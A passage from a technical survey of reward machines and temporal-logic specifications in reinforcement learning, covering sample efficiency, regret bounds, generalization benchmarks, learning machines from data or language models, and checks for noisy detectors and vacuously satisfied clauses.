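| Coffee to the office | 2 | 21,777 | 10,964 |
| Coffee and mail to the office | 4 | 28,682 | 6,087 |
| Patrol, then coffee and mail, then the office | 8 | 30,238 | 4,107 |

An optimal policy needs about 21 steps for the coffee task and 78 for the patrol task, yet QR-MaxRM learned the patrol task in less than half as many steps. Double counting would explain this. With eight machine states, each real step produces eight records of the same movement, and the copies add no new evidence about where the action leads. If QR-MaxRM counts each record as a separate try, an action passes the threshold of 39 after five real tries, compared with 20 when the machine has two states. Multiplying QR-MaxRM's steps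 by the number of machine states gives 21,928, 24,348 and 32,856, which are close to the figures in the column for R-MAX with rules. If this explanation is right, QR-Max could have gained much of the same speed without the rules by using a lower threshold.

R-MAX with rules doesn't have this problem, because it keeps a separate count for each machine state and a real step adds one to each. It is therefore fairer to estimate the effect of the rules by comparing its 97,639 steps on the largest map with the 116,237 that QR-Max needed without them. Both algorithms actually try each action about 39 times, and the rules save only 16% of the steps. A small saving is expected, since learning the machine takes 1,800 of QR-Max's 36,900 visits.

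Reading the rules and keeping separate counts thus both help mostly by sparing the agent from relearning the environment at every stage of the task. An agent that does neither can learn four to six times faster by reading the rules, but the gain is much smaller for one that already shares what it learns about the environment across stages.

Trapasso and colleagues also prove a PAC guarantee for QR-Max. It doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for temporal logic, because QR-Max maximizes a discounted return. But the guarantee requires a much higher threshold than the experiments used. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof needs at least

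$$m_E = \frac{8}{\beta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{4},$$

tries of every action in every cell, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance and $\delta$ the failure probability. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and 225 cells, this is more than 12 million. Trapasso and colleagues chose 39 by experiment, so the speed in the tables comes without the guarantee.

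For continuous positions, a version of the method groups nearby positions into buckets and treats each bucket as a cell. In small continuous office and frozen-lake environments, it came close to the best policy in about 50 episodes, while Q-learning with a neural network needed more than 500.

### What the theory predicts

Experiments on a few grids can't show how the gain changes with the size of the machine. Researchers study this question by proving bounds on an agent's *regret*, the reward it loses while learning. If $g^*$ is the best possible average reward per step, the regret after $T$ steps is

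$$T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, assume, like QR-Max, that the agent sees the machine state but has to learn how the machine moves. Their bounds depend on the *diameter* $D$ of the product MDP. This is the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs between two states of the product, for the pair of states that are hardest to connect. For machines without randomness, a standard algorithm that ignores the machine's structure has a regret of at most about

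$$D\sqrt{|S||U||A|\,T\,(|S||U| + \log T)},$$

leaving out constants. Their algorithm, which learns the environment once for all machine states, brings this down to about

$$D\sqrt{|S||A|\,T\,(|S| + \log T)}.$$

The improvement is a factor of $|U|$ when $\log T$ is small compared with $|S|$, and $\sqrt{|U|}$ when $\log T$ is large. In a grid of 225 cells, $\log T$ exceeds $|S|$ only after more than $10^{97}$ steps, so no real run gets that far. But part of the factor of $|U|$ comes from loose estimates in the standard algorithm's bound. When both algorithms use tighter estimates, the guaranteed improvement is $\sqrt{|U|}$ for runs of any length.

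Reducing regret by a factor of $\sqrt{|U|}$ reduces the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss by a factor of $|U|$. If regret grows as $C\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step is $C/\sqrt{T}$, and reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes $T = (C/\varepsilon)^2$ steps. Dividing $C$ by $\sqrt{8}$ therefore divides the number of steps by 8, close to the ratio of 7.6 in the visit counts for QR-Max.

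Some machines allow a further gain of up to $|U|$ in the regret bound. Suppose the machine states form a ring and each event moves the machine one place along it. Crossing the ring takes a long time, so $D$ is large. But a single decision can only move the machine to a neighbouring state, so the agent needs only a short trip to recover from a mistake. Bourel and colleagues replace $D$ with a smaller distance that takes this into account.

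They also prove that on some tasks, any algorithm has a regret of at least about $\sqrt{D|S||A|T}$, even if it knows the machine and its rewards from the start, because it must still learn how its actions affect the world.

Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study an agent that knows the machine's rules. Their machines can also respond at random. In one example, a warehouse robot goes to pick up an item that isn't ready 20% of the time, in which case the machine stays in the same state. For episodes of $H$ steps, the regret of their algorithm is at most about

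$$\sqrt{H|S||A|T} + H^2|S|^2|A|^{3/2} + H\sqrt{T}.$$

This bound depends on the number of machine states only through a logarithm, which the formula omits. A general algorithm on the product can guarantee no better than about $\sqrt{H|S||U||A|T}$, so the improvement is again a factor of $\sqrt{|U|}$.

The first term dominates only after a very long time. Lin and Zhang's condition is $T \ge H^3|S|^3|A|^2$. Their largest warehouse has 25 cells, 5 actions and episodes of 15 steps, so the condition requires about 1.3 billion steps. In practice, the algorithm helped much sooner. Over 16 runs per warehouse, it had lower regret than an algorithm that ignored the machine's structure, and its lead grew from the 3-by-3 warehouse to the 5-by-5 one. On a simpler task, swimming against a river's current, it had no clear advantage over the earlier algorithms of Bourel and colleagues when the river had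 5 positions, but it had a growing advantage with 10 and 15.

The bounds are worst-case guarantees, so an algorithm can do better than its bound. Bourel and colleagues point out that the hardest known problems for general algorithms cannot arise as the product of an environment and a reward machine. A general algorithm may therefore perform better on such products than its bound suggests.

### New formulas without retraining

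So far, each agent has learned a fixed set of tasks. But a designer can write a new formula in a minute, and would prefer an agent that follows it immediately. An agent with a good model of the environment can do this by planning, since the model doesn't depend on the task. Lin and Zhang prove that an agent can explore without any reward and later plan for any reward, including one that depends on the whole history. But the amount of exploration their proof requires grows with the fifth power of the number of states.

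LTL2Action takes the other approach, training a neural network on many random formulas and giving it the remaining part of the current one as an input. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, first turns the formula into an automaton and uses it to find sequences of subgoals that would satisfy the formula. Each subgoal consists of something to reach and something to avoid on the way, and the network receives a whole sequence.

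In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods in a grid of letters, a flat area with coloured zones, and an environment where a robot arm moves among coloured regions. The letters and zones change places in every episode, so the agent can't memorize a route. The familiar test formulas came from the same distribution as the training formulas, such as "avoid $d$ until you reach $e$ or $k$, then avoid $g$ until you reach $h$, then reach $i$". The unseen formulas were longer than any in training, such as "avoid $b$ until $c$ or $d$, then avoid $e$ until $f$, then reach $g$, then avoid $h$ until $i$, then reach $l$". The table shows success rates on familiar and then on unseen formulas, averaged over five training runs with 100 attempts each.

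| Method | What guides the agent | Letters | Zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The remaining formula | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | A subgoal sequence chosen by a heuristic | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-Embeddings | A summary of the automaton | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of subgoals | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
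| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to formulas with unfamiliar structure, but length alone may explain many of them. The familiar formulas have two or three stages and the unseen ones about five, roughly twice as many. If an agent is equally reliable at every stage, doubling the number of stages squares its success rate. For DeepLTL this predicts $0.83^2 = 0.69$ on letters, $0.84^2 = 0.71$ on zones and $0.98^2 = 0.96$ with the arm, within a percentage point or so of the measured rates. DeepLTL seems to handle each stage of an unseen formula about as well as each stage of a familiar one, and to fail more often because there are more stages.

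The same calculation predicts 35% for LTL2Action on letters, but LTL2Action reached only 1%, evidently because its network could not interpret the longer formulas. RAD-Embeddings also fell further than length alone would explain, to 69% on zones (85% predicted) and 75% with the arm (92% predicted).

GenZ-LTL avoids unfamiliar inputs by hiding most of the formula from the network, so a five-stage task looks like five one-stage tasks of a kind the network has practised. In these tests, it also needed the fewest steps on unseen formulas in all three environments, although one would expect seeing only one stage at a time to produce the short-sighted routes that HRM learns, such as running to the nearest coffee machine. With randomly placed zones, such routes may rarely take more steps overall. The same four researchers developed GenZ-LTL and built the benchmark, so a test by another group would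 be useful.

Agents had more trouble with permanent prohibitions. In one set of zone tasks, the agent had to keep returning to blue, go to green after each visit, and never touch yellow or magenta. GCRL-LTL broke the prohibition in 44% of attempts, DeepLTL in 32% and GenZ-LTL in 5%. GenZ-LTL treats things to avoid as hard constraints during training. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL instead use a threshold to decide when a risk is too high, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another.

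Guo and colleagues also gave a joint task to several robots, each running a policy trained without other robots. When the robots had to be in the same zone at the same time, success fell to 69% for GenZ-LTL, 51% for DeepLTL and 44% for GCRL-LTL. Under all three policies, a robot can't tell how far the others have got with their parts of the task.

### What the test domains leave untested

Every environment in these comparisons reports events without error. SpecRLBench also returns the true events at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues call perfect event detection an unrealistic assumption for many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear which machine state the agent should assume it is in.

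The tasks also suit the methods. Most are short lists of places to reach in order and things to avoid on the way, which a state machine with only a few states can track. The robot arm in SpecRLBench reaches regions but never grasps anything. New formulas in that benchmark recombine familiar colours or letters, and Guo and colleagues list adapting to events absent from training as an open problem. In all of these environments, moving works the same way at every stage, which favours methods that reuse steps across stages.

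Some grids are hard for reasons unrelated to the order of steps. On the largest office map, even an optimal policy finished the longest task in only 6.6% of attempts, because the agent often slipped onto a decoration. The step counts for that task therefore measure how soon an agent matches that low success rate.

All of these tests took place in simulation. Lin and Zhang mention that other researchers have used reward machines for robot arms and walking robots, where steps are harder to collect and detectors make mistakes. The comparisons also measure only the agent's steps, not the hours someone spent writing the formula and programming the event detectors.

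## Getting the machine from data or from a language model

Ordinary environments don't output events, so in most tests so far, an expert on the environment wrote both the events and the reward machine. Krug and Neider point out that the labelling function, the program that detects events, has to be general enough for many tasks yet specific enough for the current one, so its designer must either extend it for each new task or foresee every task. A reward machine can't express even "earn 1 for reaching cell 4" without an event for cell 4.

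An agent can instead infer the machine from the rewards it receives, or a language model can write it from a description of the task. Both approaches remove some but not all of the designer's work.

### Guessing a machine and correcting it

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) presents JIRP, an algorithm that learns the machine and the policy together. The agent trains with QRM on a guessed machine. After each episode, it compares the rewards the machine predicts with the rewards it received. If they differ, it stores the trace with its rewards and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards of all the stored traces. The machine has to be small because one that memorized every stored trace would always fit but would not predict the rewards of new traces.

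In the five-cell corridor, the first machine guessed might have a single state and always output a reward of 0. It matches the observed rewards until the agent happens to deliver coffee, which produces the trace $\emptyset, \{c\}, \emptyset, \emptyset, \emptyset, \{o\}$ and the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The smallest machine that fits this trace and its rewards still has one state, but it outputs 1 for the event $o$ and 0 for everything else.

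In the second round, the agent trains on this new guess and walks straight to the office, producing the trace $\emptyset, \{o\}$. The guess predicts a reward of 1, but the agent gets 0. No machine with one state fits both traces, because it would have to give rewards of both 0 and 1 for $o$. A machine with two states fits both traces and matches the true rule if $c$ moves it from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and the office gives a reward only in $u_1$.

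Another two-state machine fits both traces. It changes state on every step without an event, regardless of coffee, and gives a reward of 1 at the office after an even number of these steps. The successful delivery had four such steps and the failed visit had one. After the failed visit, the agent can discover the mistake by stepping back from the office to cell 3 and returning, because the machine then predicts a reward of 1 and the agent again gets 0.

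JIRP does not speed up the search for the first reward. Until the agent makes its first delivery, predicting a reward of 0 at every step is always correct, so the agent explores at random for as long as it would with plain Q-learning.

Finding the smallest machine is also hard. Deciding whether a machine with at most $k$ states fits the stored traces is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues describe how to use a logic solver to decide this, first for $k = 1$, then for $k = 2$ and so on. According to *FORM* (2025), learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states or events grows. To keep machines small, that work uses first-order logic, in which a single transition can refer to "all yellow checkpoints".

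For their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a faster method that doesn't always find the smallest machine. It builds a tree with one state for each prefix of the stored traces, then merges states as long as the result reproduces all the rewards. For the two corridor traces, the tree has eight states. Merging them in order from the root leaves two, with coffee as the transition from one to the other. Neither trace contains a second visit to the coffee machine, so the result for that case is a guess.

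The experiments compared JIRP with two baselines in three simulated environments, with ten runs each. The baselines were a hierarchical method and Q-learning with a record of which events had already occurred.

| Environment | JIRP | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Driving by right-of-way rules | Optimal within 100,000 steps | Near zero after 2 million |
| Office grid, four tasks | Optimal within 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum after 200,000 |
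| Crafting grid, four tasks | Optimal within 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum after 600,000 |

In the driving task, a car on an ordinary road had to stop at each intersection for exactly one time step, while a car on a priority road was not allowed to stop. A record of which events have occurred can't express this rule, because once the car has stopped anywhere, the record shows "stopped" for the rest of the episode. This is probably why the Q-learning baseline failed on this task.

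JIRP provably converges to an optimal policy, but only with the exact search for the smallest machine and with very long episodes. For an environment with $|S|$ states and a machine with $|U|$ states, the proof requires episodes of at least

$$2^{|S|+1}(|U|+1) - 1$$

steps. That is 191 for the corridor and more than $10^{32}$ for the office grid of 108 cells, where the experiments used 1,000. The good results therefore come without the guarantee.

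JIRP still relies on events defined by the designer. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes JIRP as assuming perfect knowledge of these events, and both that paper and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* study learning with unreliable detectors. JIRP also needs exact rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that an ordinary reward machine can output only fixed numbers. If two identical deliveries earned 1.02 and 0.97, no machine of any size would fit both.

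### Learning without named events

In Krug and Neider's *symbolic reward machines*, each transition has a condition on the raw state, such as $x < 0.5$, instead of a named event. Their algorithm, LSRM, uses the same cycle of guesses and contradictions as JIRP. In one version, the designer lists the possible conditions. In the other, she supplies only a template, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and a solver finds the limits along with the machine.

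The agent then has more possibilities to rule out. In the corridor, the successful attempt went through cells 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the failed one through cells 3 and 4, so visiting any of cells 0, 1 and 2 could explain the success. If the solver guesses $x < 2$, the agent next turns round at cell 1, goes to the office and gets nothing, which leaves only cell 0. With named events, $c$ was the only event in the successful attempt that was missing from the failed one.

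Krug and Neider tested LSRM on an office grid, on a version of the office with continuous positions, and on a modified *Mountain Car*, where the car must climb the right-hand hill, return to the valley and almost stop, and then climb the left-hand hill. Both versions of LSRM reached the best possible score on the grid. With continuous positions, their scores were good but not optimal. Agents that had the correct machine from the start also fell short there, so learning the machine can't be the only cause. A neural network that received the last 100 states but had no machine did poorly.

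The learned machines were also close to the true ones. For one continuous office task, the solver placed the edges of a target area within about 0.002 of their true positions. This task was easier to infer than coffee delivery because it gave rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for its three stages, which let the agent correct its guess after each one.

LSRM runs on a standard environment, but the designer still chooses the template and the number of conditions per machine state. The template must suit the observations. For example, a box over coordinates can describe a room, but one over pixel values is unlikely to describe an open drawer. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) presents a method that also needs no list of events. It infers "hidden triggers" from the data with integer linear programming and was tested in an office grid.

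*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows how to learn the machine from an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards or events. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the corridor, an expert in cell 2 goes left at the start but goes right after it has visited cell 0, so the machine needs at least two states.

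This method requires the transition probabilities and the expert's action probabilities after each history. The number of histories also grows quickly. For a patrol through four rooms on a grid of only 16 cells, histories of up to nine steps formed 414 million pairs that had to lead to different machine states, and storing them took 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues cut the storage to 0.15 gigabytes and the running time from two hours to one by asking only about the most informative pairs. They recovered the correct machine and grouping of cells, apart from the names.

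### Letting a language model write the machine

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plain-language description of the task and an image of the environment. One model, the generator, writes a reward machine. A second, the critic, checks it for missing events and rewards that an agent could exploit, and the generator revises its draft over several rounds. In the same way, the models write and check Python code that detects the events. The generator also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The agent's network receives this instruction as a vector, and similar instructions have similar vectors.

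For a grid task in which the agent needs a key to open a door, the generated machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.2 for dropping the key. The agent receives these rewards on top of the environment's own. The detection code reads variables inside the simulator, including one for the object the agent is carrying. The designer therefore doesn't have to write detectors, but the method still requires a program that can look up the true state of the world.

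Creus Castanver and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the machines for the first three environments in this table and open models for the fourth. They averaged their results over three training runs, too few to show how often training fails.

| Environment | Result with the generated machine | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, with keys and doors in a grid | Solved three long tasks on which every baseline failed | Advice on some machines |
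| Craftium, a game like Minecraft | Consistently mined a diamond; the baseline made minimal progress | None |
| Meta-World, five tasks for a robot arm | Higher success on most tasks than with a reward for success only | Rescaled rewards |
| XLand-MiniGrid, up to ten tasks at once | Success stayed high as tasks were added | None |

Human help fixed problems the critic had missed. One MiniGrid machine didn't allow for the agent dropping its key, and another gave rewards too rarely. In Meta-World, the robot learned to grasp an object and keep holding it because the original rewards encouraged this.

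The diamond task also shows the value of checking generated machines. GPT-4o supplied the order wood, stone, iron, diamond without help. But the machine printed in the paper attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist, so read literally, it gives a reward only for wood. The training code presumably matched rewards to events by name, since the agent did learn the later stages.

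In the ten-task test, agents given only the machine's rewards or only the instructions did worse than agents given both. Creus Castanver and colleagues also trained an agent on two tasks and found that it could solve a new task made of familiar parts without further training. This one example illustrates what the instructions make possible but doesn't measure how often agents succeed on new tasks. They also used a language model to judge 1,000 generated specifications and found that larger models made fewer mistakes when generating them. The judge came from the same Qwen family as the best generator they highlight, so it may share some of that model's errors.

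The ordinary agents in these comparisons had no intermediate rewards, no instructions and no access to the simulator's variables. The results show that having all three together helps, but not that a generated machine is as good as one written by an expert.

### Do the extra rewards change the best policy?

Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that their extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no loop earns a net reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can collect before it. These conditions aren't enough when rewards are discounted.

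Suppose a longer corridor has one coffee machine two cells to the left of the start. The office is eight cells to the right, with another coffee machine just beyond it. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 the first time it gets coffee and 1 for delivering it, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

- Going left first takes 12 steps and is worth $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9^{11} = 0.494$.
- Going right takes 10 steps and is worth $0.9^8 \times 0.2 + 0.9^9 = 0.474$.

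Both conditions hold, but the agent prefers the slower delivery because it gets the coffee reward sooner. Potential-based shaping avoids this because its extra rewards add up to the same total on every route.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal check to the generation step. ChatGPT-5 writes conditions for a behaviour tree, which then rewards progress and limits the actions available at each stage. A solver tests, for example, whether the agent can complete the task without completing one of its supposed subtasks. If so, the solver returns an example and the language model rewrites the conditions. In the hardest set of tasks, agents trained this way succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for the baselines. But the solver needs a symbolic model of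 how the environment works, which an expert also has to provide.

### Reading the events from images

A real robot has to detect events, such as a drawer being open, from camera images. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses two models for this. A language model first lists the events and writes the machine. A vision-language model then detects each event by answering one simple question about the image, such as whether the drawer is open. Since some answers are wrong, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state.

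Parac and Ardon tested the two halves separately. The generated machine matched the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and in all 120 when the language model had the expert's list of events. They trained the agents with machines written by experts. The next table shows how often the agents succeeded, averaged over five training runs. The second column is for agents that imitated the recorded attempts. The third is for agents trained without a machine, where the vision-language model judged success on the whole task.

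| Task | Imitation | Whole task judged | RM-VLM | Machine with true events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle (grid) | 22% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Six objects in order of colour (grid) | 0% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Open a drawer and a window (robot arm) | 60% | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both (robot arm) | 9% | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Put a cube in the drawer (robot arm) | 4% | 2% | 87% | 86% |
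| Red, green, then blue box (3D room) | 15% | 20% | 74% | 75% |
| Three balls in order, never a box (3D room) | 16% | 18% | 56% | 58% |

Errors in detecting events mattered most for closing and locking. The vision-language model was right about whether the drawer was open in 75% of images, and about whether the window was fully open in 59%. The window was fully open in only 36% of images, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate, at 64%. The model's accuracy on the other robot events in the test was 97% to 99%.

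All the agents in the table learned from recorded attempts, without acting in the environment during training. For the grid and the 3D room, the program that made the recordings followed the task machines, taking a useful step 70% or 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The data therefore contained much of the necessary behaviour, although imitation alone did far worse than RM-VLM. In a separate test, agents that learned the grid tasks from scratch did as well with the model's labels as with true ones. The method needs some trajectories with correct labels to estimate how often the model is wrong about each event.

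### Does the machine still count as prior knowledge?

An agent that infers a machine from its own rewards starts with the reward function as a black box and has to take steps in the environment to discover its structure. The designer provides only a list of events or a template, and a preference for small machines. These can still be a large hint. For example, an event called "at the coffee machine" singles out one cell of the corridor before the agent has taken a step.

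An inferred machine becomes useful once the agent has seen some rewards. The agent can then calculate what a step would have earned at other stages, and people can read the rule it has found. In the earlier tests of QR-Max, learning the machine's rules required few extra steps, but that agent could observe the machine state. JIRP and LSRM also have to infer which states exist.

A machine generated by a language model contains prior knowledge from the task description and the model's training data, so it can help before the environment gives its first reward. In the diamond task, the agent was rewarded for collecting wood long before it found a diamond, whereas JIRP would have predicted a reward of 0 until the agent found one.

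The language model's knowledge was not enough by itself in these experiments. A language model that chose the actions directly made no progress on the three long MiniGrid tasks. An agent also failed when its reward was the similarity between an image and a description of the goal. These comparisons date from 2025, and newer models may be able to solve such tasks directly. Even then, a small trained network needs less compute than a language model that chooses every action.

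In Parac and Ardon's tests, a vision-language model needed the machine to track which part of a task was already done, but could handle an "or" without it. They asked the model to estimate progress from shuffled images, then measured how well its estimates matched the true order, with 1 as a perfect match. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the score rose from 0.54 to 0.99 when they split the attempt at the first subgoal and asked about each part separately. For "reach a red object or a triangle", splitting made almost no difference, at 0.94 compared with 0.93.

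A generated machine can still describe a different task from the one the environment rewards. JIRP's test for contradictions would catch some of these errors. In the corridor, for example, the first successful delivery would lead it to reject a machine that put the office before the coffee. Creus Castanver and colleagues also mention a method by Alsadat and others in which a language model gives feedback to a solver that learns the machine.

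## How specifications fail and how to notice

An agent can score perfectly on its specification and still fail to do the job. The detectors may report events that didn't happen, a clause may never apply, or the formula may describe a different task from the one the designer intended. The agent's return can look the same in all three cases, so the designer has to check for each problem separately.

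| Problem | Typical symptom | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector makes errors | The machine reports success on runs that failed, or the reverse | Compare the machine's final state with the true outcome | Track a probability for each machine state |
| A clause never comes into play | Every run satisfies the clause, but no run triggers it | Make the clause harder and see if successful runs still pass | Test situations that trigger the clause |
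| The formula leaves something out | High reward and unwanted behaviour | Watch some of the runs | Add events and clauses |
| Reviewers misread the formula | They confidently approve a wrong formula | Try traces that should fail | Have a program list the traces that the formula accepts |

### One false event

Suppose a robot is looking for coffee in a large building, and on each step its detector has a 1% chance of reporting coffee where there is none. The probability of at least one false report in 100 steps is

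$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63.$$

One false report of coffee moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and no later event moves it back. The robot then goes to the office empty-handed. A missed event does less harm in this task, because the machine stays in $u_0$ and the policy for that state sends the robot back to the coffee machine. A false report of a broken vase, however, ends the episode immediately.

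How the error shows up depends on where the reward comes from. If the machine computes the reward from the same faulty detector, the robot receives 1 for arriving without coffee and its learning curve looks excellent. If a person checks the cup, the robot receives 0 while the machine reports success, and this mismatch reveals the error.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false reports if what it detects is rare. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The detector is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there isn't. If the robot enters every cell 100 times, the detector reports coffee on 198 of the 200 visits to the machines and on 106 of the 10,600 visits to other cells. Only 198 of its 304 reports, or 65%, are true.

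### Running a machine on unreliable events

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares several ways to track the reward machine's state when the agent can't observe events reliably. In its example, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't always tell gold from worthless iron pyrite.

The simplest method treats the detector's most likely label as true. At one pyrite cell, the robot assigns a 60% probability to gold. It therefore treats the cell as gold, moves the machine to the next stage and delivers pyrite.

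The robot can instead keep a probability for each machine state. After one dig at the pyrite cell, its estimated probability of having gold is 60%. If it digs there again, the usual calculation treats the second dig as independent evidence and raises the probability to $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$. A third dig raises it to 94%. The repeated digs provide no new information, because whatever made the rock look like gold the first time still does.

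A third method trains a neural network to estimate the machine state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated digs in one cell add nothing. The network needs the true events only during training.

Li and colleagues also prove that if the agent observes the full state of its environment, the best policy without access to the true events is as good as the best policy with that access. The mining robot sees its position, so it could eventually learn from the rewards which cells contain gold. If the agent observes only part of the state, losing access to the true events can lower the best return it can achieve.

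### Learning a machine from unreliable events

Learning the reward machine itself from noisy events is even harder. JIRP, which guesses a machine and corrects it, looks for one that fits every stored trace, including any that contain the detector's mistakes. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* describes a coffee task in which the detector reports the office one step too early, and no reward machine over the reported events reproduces the true rewards.

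*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that can ignore some traces. It samples several possible versions of each trace from the detector's probabilities, then looks for a small reward machine that fits most of them. It worked on the coffee task with all three detectors unreliable, as long as about 75% of their reports were true. At 50%, training didn't finish within 24 hours.

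Parać and colleagues also tried accepting every event whose probability exceeded a fixed cut-off. When 80% of reports were true, a cut-off of 70% worked well, but a cut-off of 90% rejected every event and the agent couldn't learn the task.

The current version of Prob-IRM, from October 2026, uses neural networks and also handles continuous environments. On the office grid, it learned to deliver coffee, or coffee and mail, about as well as an agent with a correct hand-made machine, even when only 80% of reports of the first required event were true. A method that ignored noise did well with perfect detectors but much worse with noisy ones. A neural network with a memory but no machine never solved the office tasks consistently.

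Long tasks remain difficult. When 80% of reports were true, agents learned to visit up to three places in order. They did worse with four and far worse with five, because error-free traces become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

The 80% level is also less severe than it sounds, because with two coffee machines in 108 cells, a detector whose reports are 80% reliable is wrong on only one reading in 213. A more realistic test used detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and equal 1 for a perfect detector, were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. With these detectors, neither Prob-IRM nor the hand-made machine reached the best performance. Parac and Ardon's robot arm had a similar problem when a vision-language model was wrong about whether a window was open.

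The correct machine isn't always the best one to use with noisy detectors. When all the detectors in the coffee task were unreliable, Prob-IRM's learned machine outperformed the correct, hand-made one. The hand-made machine had a small probability of wrongly marking the task as complete on every step, which added up over many steps and ended some episodes too early.

Prob-IRM checks its reward machine after each run. If the machine assigned probability $p$ to the run's actual outcome (success, failure or neither), the error is $-\ln p$, which is 0.1 for $p = 0.9$ and 2.3 for $p = 0.1$. When the average error exceeds 0.6, Prob-IRM searches for a better machine. A designer can check a hand-written machine the same way, provided someone knows how each run ended.

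Checking a learned reward machine against observed rewards can't catch every mistake. Suppose the task is to visit the coffee machine and then the office, and the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine. The smallest reward machine that fits the data then rewards reaching the office, without requiring a visit to the coffee machine first. It predicts every reward correctly in this building. In a building with a second entrance that bypasses the coffee machine, it would wrongly reward an agent for going straight to the office.

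### Clauses that never come into play

A hand-written formula can have the opposite fault, a clause that the environment never tests. Suppose the corridor has a vase in cell 5, beyond the office. Instead of ending the episode when the vase breaks, the designer requires the robot to sound an alarm afterwards:

$$\mathbf{G}(d \rightarrow \mathbf{F}a).$$

The best route never enters cell 5, so the robot has never broken anything and every run satisfies this clause. Logicians say that such a run satisfies the clause *vacuously*. The robot may not have learned to sound the alarm, but a reviewer who sees a satisfaction rate of 100% might conclude that it reports breakages.

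Bacchiani, whose September 2026 audit includes the earlier example of the "act" and "reset" cells, detects this by making the formula harder to satisfy. In the corridor, the test would replace $a$ with "false", so nothing counts as sounding the alarm. The clause then means "never break the vase". If a successful run also satisfies this harder version, the alarm played no part in its success. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that satisfy the harder version, and it is 1 on the best route through the corridor.

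A high vacuity score can result from the agent's behavior or from the environment. In the grid with the "act" and "reset" cells, the agent's behavior is the cause, because an equally short route would have triggered the clause. Bacchiani trained 50 agents under each of three reward schemes and compared each agent with others that had similar returns and satisfaction rates. On average, agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula had vacuity scores 0.24 higher than comparable agents, while agents trained with potential-based shaping had scores 0.17 lower. The reward scheme therefore affected whether agents triggered the clause, although their returns and satisfaction rates didn't show it.

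In Bacchiani's version of the office grid, all agents avoided the decorations because the map has a free route around them. Their perfect record on the clause against breaking decorations therefore reflects the map more than the training. The same clause matters a great deal on Trapasso and colleagues' slippery maps, where even an optimal policy often breaks decorations.

If nothing in the environment can trigger the clause, the designer shouldn't credit the training for satisfying it. If the agent could have triggered the clause but didn't, she can test it in situations that do trigger it, for example by starting some runs with the vase already broken.

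### Did the clause influence training?

Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, training a new agent and comparing it with the original agent can be misleading. If some policy always satisfies the original formula, it also satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both under a reward for satisfaction. The two agents may still behave differently, but only because the learning algorithm happened to find different policies among the equally good ones.

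Weakening part of a formula can also produce something useless, such as a formula that is always true or one identical to the result of weakening another part. Bacchiani checked 4,526 places in 173 published task specifications where a researcher might try this. Only 631, or 14%, passed the basic checks.

Comparing agents trained on two incompatible formulas is a better way to measure a formula's influence on training. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the "act" cell and 50 to avoid it, and both groups could earn the same task return. Every agent learned the behavior it was trained for, and the places the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain. These results come from small environments where a program can compute the best policies exactly. In larger ones, the scores would be statistical estimates.

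### Satisfying the formula but missing the purpose

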